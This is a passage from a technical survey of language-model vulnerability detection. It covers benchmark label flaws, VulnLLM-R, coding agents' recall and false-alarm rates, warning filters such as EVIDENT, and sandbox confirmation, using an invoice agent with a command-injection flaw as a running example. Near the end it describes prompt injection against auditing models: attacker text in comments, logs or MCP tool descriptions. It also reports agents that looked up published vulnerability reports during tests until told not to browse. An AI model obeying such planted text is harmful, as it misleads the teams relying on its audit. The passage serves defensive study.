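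Class balance also affects how to interpret a detector's score. In BigVul, only 4.5% of functions are labelled vulnerable, so a detector that labels every function safe is 95.5% accurate. In Devign, 47.9% are labelled vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have an F1 of about 65%, close to the 67.86% that Risse and colleagues cite as the best published result. Real projects are far less balanced than either dataset. FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program that one team prepared for testing, had two known vulnerabilities and 3,347 functions to check. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 167 false alarms there and find at most two vulnerabilities.

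A classifier can also score well by using superficial cues. Risse and colleagues trained a simple model only on how often each word occurs in a function, which discards the order of the code and therefore its logic. It scored about as well as state-of-the-art detectors. Length is another cue, because fixes tend to add checks. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, the fixed one is longer 87.5% of the time, so always picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one would be right that often.

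### A function that is safe or unsafe depending on its caller

Even with perfect labels, the text of a function may not contain enough information to tell whether the function is vulnerable. The following C code is a simplified version of a function from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running trained models on small devices. The original is in DiverseVul because of a published vulnerability, CVE-2021-29599.

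```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

Division by zero crashes the program. Suppose that one service reads `num_splits` from a file that any user can upload, and passes it on unchecked. A user can then take the service down with a file that contains a zero, so the function is vulnerable. A second service checks the number before the call:

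```c
if (num_splits <= 0) return ERROR;
size = slice_size(input_size, num_splits);
```

The text of `slice_size` is identical in two services, but nobody can trigger the crash in the service where every caller guards against it. A classifier that receives only this text must return the same probability for both services, so it will be wrong about one of them at any threshold.

Risse and colleagues found that recognising each of the 151 truly vulnerable functions in their sample required information from outside that function. Usually this was how another function behaved (43% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset) or what values an argument could take (40% to 47%). Yet 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed defined the task as judging a single function by itself.

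The figure of 151 out of 151 partly reflects a strict standard. A reviewer who saw only `slice_size` could reasonably ask for a check against zero, and a classifier that flags unguarded divisions might usefully prompt such a review. The researchers also blamed the called function whenever the fix could have gone in either that function or its caller, which favours cases that depend on the caller. But the datasets have no "suspicious" label, so a high score on them still cannot come from the function's logic alone.

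In agent code, too, whether a function is vulnerable can depend on its callers. For example, if `fetch_page` passes its command to a helper that runs it, the helper is harmless as long as callers supply only fixed commands, but vulnerable once a caller supplies text from the model.

### VulnLLM-R

More recent work tries to replace pattern matching with explicit reasoning. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to write out an analysis of the states a program can reach, then give a verdict and a CWE number.

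The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and used two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, as teachers. Each teacher analysed every training sample eight times. The researchers discarded analyses with a wrong verdict and kept the shortest correct ones. When every attempt at a sample failed, they gave the teachers written hints about that type of flaw and tried again, which produced about 30% more usable data. They trained the small model to imitate the analyses, then trained it on summaries of those analyses to shorten its reasoning.

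The training set had 6,382 vulnerable and 6,585 safe samples. A model trained on PrimeVul as published did poorly, which the researchers attributed to wrong labels and missing context. In one PrimeVul pair, the fix introduced a new vulnerability. Using only patched functions as safe samples encouraged the model to learn shortcuts, so the researchers added ordinary functions that had never been part of a fix. They also removed any sample that shared 20 consecutive tokens with another.

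The paper compares VulnLLM-R with a version that learned to give the verdict without any reasoning. The scores are F1:

| Test set | VulnLLM-R | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Python, all | 0.723 | 0.797 |
| Python, flaw types absent from training | 0.719 | 0.497 |
| C, all | 0.737 | 0.784 |
| C, flaw types absent from training | 0.776 | 0.683 |
| Java, a language absent from training | 0.870 | 0.727 |

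The version without reasoning did better on the full Python and C sets but much worse on unfamiliar types of flaw. Reasoning therefore seems to help with generalisation but reduce performance on familiar flaws. The evidence for Python is weak because the whole Python test set contains only 71 vulnerable functions. The paper's C result is also unclear, because another of its tables gives an F1 of 0.601 for C and C++ together.

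The Java result is probably the least informative, although it looks strongest. All the Java samples come from Juliet, a public suite of synthetic test programs, and the training data included Juliet's C and C++ programs. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that such suites may have been in language models' original training data, so high scores could reflect memorisation.

On these test sets, VulnLLM-R outscored CodeQL and Meta's static analyser, Infer. It also beat two commercial models from the first half of 2025, but *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that newer general models have reached an F1 of 0.71 to 0.83 on samples from the same benchmark.

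A second comparison, on whole projects, addresses the missing-context problem. For each function, the software around VulnLLM-R supplies the code along three randomly chosen call paths that lead to it, and the model can request other functions by name. Nie and colleagues ran this system on five real projects, including FreeRDP, that the organisers of a DARPA competition had modified and that contain 25 vulnerabilities by the paper's list. CodeQL found two of them. VulnLLM-R and the two commercial models, given the same context, found the most, and VulnLLM-R took less than an hour per project.

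As in the ClawAudit study, the scoring was lenient and favoured detectors that flag a lot, because a model was credited with finding a vulnerability if it flagged any function that the official fix changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, flagged 1,834 of FreeRDP's 3,347 functions. VulnLLM-R had the lowest false-positive rate of the three models. It also led the researchers to 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of five popular repositories. This is the most convincing result, because no model could have memorised those vulnerabilities from a benchmark.

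Cichoń and Dmitruk later tested VulnLLM-R independently on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. It got 7.3% of pairs right and reversed 3.5%. Its net score was +0.046, counting only pairs with a readable verdict. Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size without security training, scored +0.122. The other six security-trained models in the study did no better than VulnLLM-R, and three of the seven scored below zero.

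This test put VulnLLM-R at a disadvantage by supplying single functions without their callers and by using a general prompt, which the model often answered in the format of its own training. As a result, 27% of its outputs had no verdict line that the scoring program could read. When other language models read the answers instead, the share of correct pairs rose from 7% to 12%. The comparison with Qwen3-8B does not show that security training did harm, because VulnLLM-R was built from an older model. However, some of the pairs came from PrimeVul and ARVO, two sources of VulnLLM-R's training data, and any overlap should have helped it. VulnLLM-R probably depends heavily on the context its own software retrieves, in which case a team should not use the model without that context.

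VulnLLM-R also writes out an analysis that a reviewer can check, rather than giving only a probability. But a model can reach a correct verdict for a wrong reason, so *Beyond True or False* (2026) scores the verdict and the reason separately.

### Too few examples from agents

Agent developers have much less training data. *LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 studies and found that C and C++ dominate the datasets, which mostly label single functions or files. Much agent code is in Python, and VulnLLM-R's training set had only 1,281 vulnerable Python samples, covering 18 types of flaw. None of its source datasets is specific to agents. OpenClawBench could supply labels, but it has only about 7% as many advisories as VulnLLM-R had vulnerable training samples, and a classifier trained on them might learn patterns specific to OpenClaw. A team without a large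 private dataset probably can't train a reliable classifier for agent code from scratch.

More data would not solve every problem either. A classifier trained on a thousand labelled copies of `get_bills` would still have no information about whether customers or accountants use the tool.

With a few examples, a team can improve the instructions given to an existing language model instead of training a new one. Ceka, Valecha and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis*, tried this for four types of flaw, including command injection. In one variant, they showed a model three pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, asked it to write instructions for spotting that flaw, and added those instructions to the prompt. When DeepSeek-R1 was the detector, every prompting strategy outperformed the static-analyser baseline, and the best raised accuracy by as much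 as 31.6%. They tested on fragments of code, where static analysers struggle because they cannot trace data through missing functions, so the advantage may be smaller on a complete repository.

Another option is to store descriptions of past vulnerabilities and add the most similar ones to the prompt, as the detector Vul-RAG does. The choice of model may matter little with this method. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) found that a newer coding model raised the share of correct pairs by only two percentage points, and that a general model did about as well as a coding model. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that general models often beat code-specialised ones when given few or no examples, though training on the specific task helped.

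A team should keep most of its examples for testing, in pairs, with the callers included. Even 20 pairs can expose a detector that flags everything, but they cannot show much more. If a detector labels both examples correctly in 12 of 20 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, which is clearly above the 25% expected from coin flips but too wide to rank two decent detectors.

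## Using a language model to review a whole repository

A coding agent is an LLM agent with tools for searching files, reading them and running commands. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents designed mainly to write software, but a team can also ask one to look for vulnerabilities in a repository. Unlike a classifier that receives one function, a coding agent can search for the function's callers and read them.

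### From one function to an investigation

Suppose the invoice agent's developers split the page-fetching tool into two functions. `fetch_page` now builds the command line and calls `run_cmd`, a helper in another file, to run it in a shell. Neither Agent Audit nor a function-level classifier would connect the two functions.

A coding agent might begin with a text search for `subprocess`, which leads it to `run_cmd`. It then searches for calls to `run_cmd` and finds three. Two pass fixed commands, and the third is in `fetch_page`, where the `@tool` line indicates that the model fills in the address. The agent suspects that an address containing a semicolon will make the shell run a second command. To test this, it starts the tool in a sandbox, passes it an address followed by `; touch proof.txt`, and checks whether `proof.txt` exists. If it does, the flaw is real, and the developers get an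 input that reproduces it. If it doesn't, the agent can go back to the code and look for a check it overlooked.

An investigation like this could also expose the missing ownership check in `get_bills`, which taint analysis and classifiers cannot detect. The agent could read in the documentation that customers use the chat, then log in as one test customer and ask for another customer's bills.

However, a coding agent decides at each step what to read next and may finish without opening the file that contains the flaw, whereas a taint analyser follows every path its rules describe on every run. Researchers have therefore also built specialised detectors that leave less to the model. These detectors follow a fixed sequence of steps and call a language model only for some of them, such as deciding whether a function releases memory.

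### Recall on known vulnerabilities

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared five specialised detectors, two coding agents and four traditional analysers. The coding agents were Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic now both have newer models.

The researchers measured recall on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types, including memory leaks, path traversal and command injection, in real C, C++ and Java projects. A detector got credit only if it reported the vulnerable point in the program, which is stricter than the file-level matching in the ClawAudit study. The researchers then ran the detectors on 24 current open-source projects and modules, where nobody knew how many vulnerabilities remained, and estimated what share of the warnings was false. In the table, the specialised detectors (RepoAudit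 to INFERROI) use GPT-5.4, and a dash means the detector does not handle the language.

| Detector | Recall, C/C++ | False discovery rate, C/C++ | Recall, Java | False discovery rate, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 60% | 9% | 64% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| RepoAudit | 2% | 95% | – | – |
| KNighter | 0% | 96% | – | – |
| IRIS | – | – | 31% | 79% |
| LLMDFA | – | – | 3% | 100% |
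| INFERROI | – | – | 66% | 96% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 86% | 14% | 77% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 100% | 7% | 93% |
| SpotBugs | – | – | 15% | 86% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0% | 86% | – | – |

Recall here counts only the types of flaw each detector supports, so INFERROI's 66% applies only to resource leaks. Of all 265 vulnerabilities, Claude Code found 192 (72%), Codex 165 (62%) and CodeQL 37 (14%).

Li and colleagues compared coding agents with standard rules. They chose the relevant queries from CodeQL's official set and wrote none for the projects under test, and ClawAudit's results suggest that project-specific queries can make a large difference. In one experiment, on the 50 memory leaks in the test set, they gave four of the detectors a list of the functions that each project uses to allocate and release memory. CodeQL then found 28 leaks instead of 3, RepoAudit 24 instead of none, Codex 45 instead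 of 34, and Claude Code 48 instead of 40. The list cut CodeQL's gap to Codex from 62 percentage points to 34, so a good part of CodeQL's deficit came from missing knowledge about the projects.

The coding agents had to work out this knowledge, and often failed in large files. In one case, a Linux kernel function allocated a message with the kernel's own `nlmsg_new` and returned early without releasing it. Both agents searched the file, which has more than 17,000 lines, for allocation functions, but neither recognised `nlmsg_new` as one. Incomplete searches like this account for about 90% of the C and C++ vulnerabilities that the agents missed. A team could probably help an agent by listing the functions in the team's code that read outside text, run commands or check permissions, although the experiment covered only memory leaks.

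The steps around the model seem to matter as much as the model. With GPT-5.4, RepoAudit found 2 of the 110 C and C++ vulnerabilities, while Codex found 66. RepoAudit comes with a short list of common allocation functions. It also prompts the model to describe program paths in a set format, and its later steps often failed to parse those descriptions. Newer models hardly improved the recall of the specialised detectors. IRIS, which uses a model to label sources and sinks for CodeQL, found 43 of 105 vulnerabilities with GPT-4 and 33 with GPT-5.4.

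These recall figures may be too high, because the vulnerabilities and their fixes were public and the models may have seen them in training. The researchers turned off internet search and found no sign in the agents' logs that they were relying on published reports, but such reliance would not necessarily show up in the logs.

The results for command injection, which bear most directly on the invoice agent, are among the worst. Codex found 2 of 11 known command injections, its lowest recall for any type of flaw, and Claude Code found 5. In the three live projects that the researchers scanned for command injection, Codex and Claude Code raised a total of 15 warnings, all of them false.

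### False alarms in current projects

Li and colleagues sampled 6,442 warnings from the live projects, and 5,896 of them, or about 92%, were false. This percentage is a poor guide to a typical detector, because they took up to 300 warnings from each detector on each project, so the noisiest detectors dominate the sample. IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,870 of the false warnings.

Codex had the lowest false discovery rates, 9.09% for C and C++ and 31.82% for Java. Both rates are uncertain because Codex raised only 22 warnings in each case. For C and C++, 2 were false, giving a 95% interval of about 3% to 28%. For Java, 7 were false, giving an interval of about 16% to 53%.

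Codex also labelled warnings as true or false, including its own. The researchers reviewed 621 of these labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them. They sampled up to five warnings labelled true and five labelled false for each detector and project. As a detector, Codex never exceeded these limits, so the sample should have included all 44 of its own warnings, but the researchers don't report their agreement on those separately.

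A larger problem is that Codex achieved its low rate by reporting very little. In gpac, a multimedia project, it reported four null-pointer errors, but when the researchers asked it to judge 300 of CodeQL's null-pointer warnings in the same project, it accepted 72 as genuine. In OpenOLAT, a Java project, it reported one path traversal and accepted 18 of CodeQL's 63 warnings. In a third project, Tika, neither agent found a real command injection, but Codex accepted one warning from Semgrep and one from SpotBugs. Several warnings can stem from the same mistake, and some of the accepted ones may be harmless in practice, but Codex evidently missed many flaws that it could recognise once another tool had pointed them out.

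Li and colleagues attribute Codex's advantage over Claude Code to more thorough investigation of each suspicion, because Codex made 32 tool calls per reported warning and Claude Code made 21. But Codex made fewer calls overall, about 59 per project against 113, and its ratio is higher because it reported a third as many warnings. It could equally have investigated less and left out warnings it was unsure of.

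The most common cause of false warnings, at 63%, was treating an ordinary operation as dangerous. IRIS, for instance, labelled Java's `Map.put()`, which stores a value in a table, as a sink. Another 15% came from losing context across functions. Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function returned early without releasing some memory, but the function's caller released it. In 9% of cases, the detector overlooked a check, a sanitizer or a later release. The detectors with the most false warnings again account for most of these shares. For CodeQL, lost context was the most common cause, at 36%.

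Some mistakes come from treating pieces of code as if they run together when they never do. For example, the text editor Vim has two versions of one function, each for a different operating system. A model assumed that the first of two consecutive calls ran one version and the second ran the other, although no build of Vim contains both.

### What a scan costs

The most expensive scan in the study cost $1,247.66 for a single project, using RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5. The slowest scan, using LLMDFA, took more than three days. Both programs make many separate model calls to trace paths through the code. The coding agents were much cheaper because they read only the code they selected. Codex averaged $5.38 and 15 minutes per project, and Claude Code averaged $9.67 and 13 minutes. Semgrep finished in under a minute and had no model costs.

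Reviewing the coding agents' warnings probably costs more than generating them. Codex raised 44 warnings over the 24 projects, of which 35 were real, and Claude Code raised 131, of which 28 were real. Model fees were about $4 per real finding for Codex and $8 for Claude Code. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per warning, each real finding takes about 13 minutes of review with Codex and 47 with Claude Code.

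A team that scanned its whole repository after each of 20 daily changes would pay about $108 a day at Codex's average price. It could instead run Semgrep on every change and the coding agent once a week or before a release.

### Repeated runs

A single scan may not be enough, because the same agent with the same instructions can find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next. Li and colleagues ran each configuration that uses a language model only once, so we can't tell from their results how much this matters. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) ran every test three times in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*.

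The researchers chose four plugins for WordPress, the website software, each with one known vulnerability that an attacker can exploit without logging in. Six models, working as coding agents, searched each plugin with five prompts, the shortest of which began "Find vuln." In early trials, some agents went online and found the published vulnerability reports, so the researchers added an instruction not to browse.

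At least one model found the path traversal, the SQL injection and the remote code execution, but none found the fourth flaw, a cross-site scripting vulnerability (which lets an attacker plant a script in a page that other people open). The free edition of Semgrep found none of the four, though it raised 19 other warnings. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest detection rate, at 63% across all plugins, prompts and runs. MiniMax M2.5, whose weights anyone can download, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro at 48%, and the two Qwen models reached 35% and 37%.

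A model's average can be stable even when its individual results vary between runs. Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in 7 of 20 combinations of plugin and prompt in each of the three runs, but its result changed between runs for half of the combinations. Gemini gave the same result all three times for 95% of combinations, Codex for 85%, and Claude and MiniMax for 75%. A model can also be consistent by repeatedly missing a flaw, and Gemini had the most combinations in which it missed the flaw every time.

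Repeating a scan helps with flaws that the model finds some of the time. If one run finds a flaw with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then *k* runs find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 50%, three runs raise the chance of finding a flaw to 87.5%. But false alarms accumulate in the same way, and repetition doesn't help when the model misunderstands the flaw. In 90 attempts, no model correctly identified the flaw in the fourth plugin, which makes the user's text safe, then rearranges it in a way that undoes the protection. In the logs, models that examined this code saw the first step and concluded that an attack was impossible. The researchers also suspect that some models skipped the code because it runs only with an option that is off by default.

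Naming the type of vulnerability in the prompt improved detection, but longer and more elaborate instructions made little difference. Since a team doesn't know which types its code contains, it can run a separate scan for each likely one.

This study tested the models on only four flaws, which is too few to rank them reliably. Neef and colleagues also could not check the more than 1,600 findings in the agents' reports, so they give no false discovery rate.

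An older benchmark has more vulnerabilities but much less code. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 against SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code on ten C# projects with 63 vulnerabilities. The models had F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 for the analysers. The models' advantage came from higher recall, but they often gave the wrong line or column for a flaw.

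The ten projects contain only 3,500 to 5,500 characters each, so a whole project fits into one prompt and the model never has to search. They also contain about one vulnerability per 700 characters, so even a detector that flags code indiscriminately will often be right. The scores are therefore little evidence of precision on ordinary code.

### The record on real software

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a "systematization of knowledge" by researchers at the US standards institute NIST and two universities, collects evidence of what vulnerability detection systems have done on real software rather than on a benchmark's fixed set of cases. The researchers rated each system by how much of the work it left to people, and counted a result only if most of what the system delivered was correct. They conclude that by October 2025, agents had found vulnerabilities, proved that they were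 real and patched them without human intervention.

Google's agent Big Sleep reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in real code in 2024. In 2025, systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found and patched vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities for the contest, so Lbath and colleagues treat those results only as benchmark evidence. By around June 2025, companies that pay for vulnerability reports through the platform HackerOne had judged 72% of 886 closed reports from the agent XBOW to be genuine. In October, Google announced that open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from its agent CodeMender.

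The strongest results come from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human help. Independent firms later confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed, some of them in code that experts had examined for years.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached the same level of independence for finding and proving vulnerabilities in April 2026, when Google's Chrome team confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Lbath and colleagues only infer that open-weight models can patch vulnerabilities with the same independence, based on benchmarks and the results of similar systems.

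Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and it relies heavily on language models. Agents built on Claude read the sources and proposed the ratings. When two of the researchers first rated 16 entries on their own, they agreed with the agents on 10. They clarified their criteria, had the agents redo the ratings, and then reviewed every entry.

From January to October 2026, organisations published 89,749 CVE records, the standard public entries for disclosed vulnerabilities, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Records that list an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in those ten months, still less than 3% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because most records list no tool. How much of the increase is due to language models is unknown.

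### Why the accounts differ

RepoAudit appears in both accounts, with almost opposite results. Lbath and colleagues record that maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it reported in 2025. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 90% of its warnings were false, whichever of two models it used. The most likely explanation is that maintainers see only the bugs somebody sends them, and researchers have good reason to check a bug before reporting it under their own names. Li and colleagues counted every warning it produced, or a sample of up to 300, on projects that RepoAudit's developers had not chosen.

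Selection also affects the systematization as a whole, because it records the highest level that any system has reached, and a poor result elsewhere does not lower the rating. Maintainers' experiences have varied widely. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, while those of wolfSSL, an encryption library, confirmed 97% in the programme they described in 2026.

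Requiring an agent to trigger a flaw before reporting it also makes a large difference, because the agent will drop many of its wrong guesses. The agent in the example above would drop its hypothesis about `run_cmd` if no file appeared. Some flaws are easier to prove than others. A memory error can crash the program, which a script can detect, but proving that `get_bills` is at fault requires two test accounts and someone to decide that customers may not see each other's bills.

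The amount of computation probably matters too. The coding agents in Li and colleagues' study stopped after about 15 minutes on average, on projects of up to six million lines. A company that cares about one codebase can assign many agents to it, each with a few files, and let them work for days. The model matters as well, and most teams cannot use Mythos Preview, but they may not need it. In October 2026, a published harness using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, reviewed one production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports were true.

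All these success rates measure precision. Lbath and colleagues chose it because people can check every result a system delivers, whereas nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it missed in real software. A team that gets ten correct findings from an agent therefore can't tell how many others remain.

Finding vulnerabilities is also of limited use if nobody fixes them. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 5% of the 3,216 findings that Anthropic had sent them directly, and 25% of the 1,871 that a firm had reviewed first. They had fixed 94% of Big Sleep's reports, though there were only 87. The programmes differ in the age and severity of their findings, so the review alone may not explain the gap. A team that scans its own agent has an advantage because the people who receive the findings can change the code.

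### Agent software and MCP servers

None of the three comparisons includes an LLM agent or an MCP server. Li and colleagues tested C, C++ and Java, Neef and colleagues tested PHP, and Gnieciak and Szandala tested C#, whereas much agent code is in Python. Some flaws, such as command injection, work much the same way in an agent's tool as in a web application, and a coding agent can trace a command across files in any common language. But a reviewer of agent code also has to treat tool arguments and stored memories as untrusted input, and these studies do not measure how often a language model does so.

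The closest direct evidence is Hou and colleagues' study of runaway loops in real agent code, in which reviewers confirmed most of the candidates that a language model had kept. This is a good result, but the study covered only one type of flaw, and the model judged only candidates that written rules had already found.

A language model may have an advantage in reviewing MCP servers because it can compare a tool's plain-language description with what the code does. It should be able to flag a tool that is described as fetching the weather but also reads the user's password files. It might also detect instructions hidden in a description, which the keyword scanner mcp-sec-audit mostly rated as low risk. Yet neither the comparisons nor the systematization gives a recall or a false discovery rate for language models that audit MCP servers, so a team should treat this advantage as untested.

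A model auditing somebody else's server may also be misled by text that an attacker wrote, such as a comment claiming that a function has already passed a security review. Rule-based scanners do not have this risk. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which text planted in log files misled a model analysing the logs for attacks. The audit should therefore run in a sandbox without passwords or access to internal systems, and a clean report on an untrusted server is weak evidence that the server is safe.

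A team can estimate recall on its own agent's code by putting old vulnerabilities, such as the shell command in `fetch_page` and the missing ownership check in `get_bills`, back into a copy of the repository, removing any comments or history that give them away, and running the scan several times. At the average prices above, ten runs would cost between $54 and $97. A handful of planted flaws is too few for a precise recall figure, but if the scan misses the flaw in `get_bills` in all ten runs, the team knows that it needs another way to catch missing ownership checks.

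## Combining rules with models and confirming the findings

Written rules miss flaws that depend on functions nobody has described, and a coding agent may never open the right file. A team can combine the two by having a model write the missing rules or sort the scanner's warnings into real and false. It can also run the suspicious code in a sandbox to check whether a finding is real.

### Having a model write the rules

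In IRIS, the model only labels the functions that a project calls as sources or sinks. Ready-made CodeQL queries then use these labels to trace the data. According to *Less Is More* (2026), IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 vulnerabilities in a benchmark of Java projects, where CodeQL alone found 27. But a wrong label, such as the one that made `Map.put()` a sink, causes false warnings wherever the function occurs. In the invoice agent, a model could label the parameters of every `@tool` function as sources. CodeQL already treats a shell command as a sink and can follow the address from `fetch_page` into `run_cmd`, so it may need no other labels.

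*QLPro* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a model write whole CodeQL queries. It first extracts the functions that a Java project calls, and the model sorts them into sources, sinks and neither. The model's label for a function can depend on which other functions are in the prompt, so QLPro has it label each function in three different groups and keeps the majority label. The model then pairs sources with sinks and writes a query for each pair. If a query doesn't compile, a second model reads the error message and suggests a correction.

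On ten projects with 62 known vulnerabilities, QLPro found 41 and CodeQL's official queries found 24. Much of the gain came from the repair step. QLPro found 29 with a single copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a second copy, more of the queries compiled (90.9%) and it found 41. But a query that compiles can still describe the wrong pattern. Hu and colleagues don't report how many warnings were false, which is a serious gap for a method that produced 1,749 working queries.

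KNighter uses a model to turn a bug-fixing commit into a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer, which then searches for the same mistake elsewhere. *KNighter* (2025) reports 92 new bugs in the Linux kernel, on average 4.3 years old, with 77 confirmed and 16 assigned CVE numbers. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, KNighter had a recall of 0%, possibly because a checker built from one fix is unlikely to find a different mistake. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) adds that models struggle to write checkers that follow data between functions for this analyser. The approach still suits a team that has just repaired `fetch_page` and wants to know whether its other tools contain the same flaw.

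None of this helps much with missing ownership checks. *QLCoder* (2025), another system that writes complete CodeQL queries, succeeded for 31 of 48 path traversals and 12 of 20 code injections, but for only one of six flaws in permissions, access control and authorization. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but one would expect this result if the model isn't told who may see what.

### Filtering a scanner's warnings

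*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) uses a false alarm from CodeQL and Semgrep to explain why a language model might make a good filter. In the example, a program stores a user's text in a table under one key and a fixed word under another, then reads back the fixed word and puts it into a shell command. The command is harmless, but both tools report it because they don't track which key holds the user's text. The language model receives the warning and access to the code, and decides whether the vulnerability is real.

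They tested the idea on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,325 are safe. At least one of four scanners flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3%. But it also dismissed 314 real vulnerabilities, or 22% of those it judged.

The losses depended on the type of flaw. The agent dismissed 2.4% of command injections and 1.1% of SQL injections, where it could follow the data from source to sink. It dismissed 77% of the weak-cryptography flaws, 77% of the trust-boundary violations and half of the cookies that lacked a security flag. There, it sometimes treated the warning as advice on good practice or assumed a protection that did not exist. A team could use this filter on warnings about shell commands, but letting it close warnings about permissions or settings would be reckless.

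The OWASP programs are artificial and public, so Xiong and Zhang also collected 50 CodeQL warnings from five C and C++ projects. The projects had fixed the vulnerabilities 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ended. The agent recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissed 1 of the 28 correct warnings. A single prompt without tools recognised only 8 false alarms, and adding the files that the agent had opened did not improve the result. The step-by-step search therefore seems to matter more than the amount of code in the prompt. But at least 12 of the 22 false alarms concerned unused variables, which are often easier to check than security questions because a text search for later uses can settle them.

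*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best techniques removed 94–98% of false positives at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Such figures are best read alongside the number of real bugs wrongly discarded. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that these evaluations are also weak because they measure only the end result, not how the model treats incorrect evidence from a scanner.

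Dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one, because a single run that triggers the flaw confirms it, but a dismissal is correct only if no possible run does. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore built EVIDENT, a filter that leaves the decision to a static analyser instead of the model. The model writes a small C program that sets up the conditions under which the suspicious code runs. The analyser, Frama-C/Eva, then examines that program, accounting for every possible value of each input. EVIDENT drops the warning only if the analyser rules out the error.

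The model can still spoil the result by writing a program that covers too few cases. In one Android driver, the code rejects any number above 16, then uses the number as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. A certain large negative number passes this check but becomes 17 when the code converts it to a smaller type, so the loop writes past the end of the array. If the model's program only allowed inputs between 0 and 16, the analyser would miss this bug. EVIDENT therefore makes every numeric input cover the full range of its type and checks that the small program still exercises the path in the original warning.

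The researchers compared the filters on 200 warnings from Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. All the filters in the table used GPT-5.5.

| Filter | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens, an LLM-based filter | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

When GPT-5.5 made the final decision using the analyser's results, it dismissed four real bugs and removed no more false alarms than EVIDENT did.

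EVIDENT leaves a reviewer with 98 warnings, compared with 58 for plain Codex, and the 40 extra warnings include 18 real bugs. Xiong and Zhang needed about 20 hours to label 50 warnings in Java projects, and Li, Jiang and colleagues needed more than 150 hours to inspect and classify 355 reports, so a careful review takes about 25 minutes per warning. At that rate, reviewing the extra warnings would take about 17 hours, which is a good use of the time for 18 more bugs.

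EVIDENT kept all 40 real bugs, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that it never loses one. A filter that dismissed 7% of real bugs would still keep all 40 about one time in twenty. EVIDENT also needs a precise analyser for the language being checked. Frama-C analyses C, so a team whose agent is written in Python can't use EVIDENT as it stands. The team can instead use a model to rank warnings without deleting any, and have somebody check a random sample of the lowest-ranked ones.

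### Running the code

A team can confirm a finding by running the code in a sandbox with an input that should trigger the flaw, as the coding agent did with `run_cmd`. Such tests can also expose flaws that a scanner missed.

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) measured how often Python code passes static checks but fails when run. They scanned 1,355 samples with Bandit and Semgrep, and 654 produced no warning. A language model then examined each of these files five times and kept a suspected flaw only if it appeared in at least three runs, which left 394 suspected flaws in 235 files. For each one, a second agent wrote a test program and ran it in an isolated container. The tests confirmed or partly confirmed a flaw in 95 files, or 14.5% of the 654 that had passed the scanners.

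This rate does not apply to production code, because the samples come from collections of risky or deliberately vulnerable programs. It also varied between collections. The tests confirmed 34% of suspected flaws in one and 5% in another. Both agents used the same small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so they may have made the same mistakes. Still, the study gives teams good reason not to treat a clean Bandit and Semgrep report as evidence of security, because neither scanner had flagged some of the flaws that the tests often confirmed, such as weak random-number generators (CWE-338).

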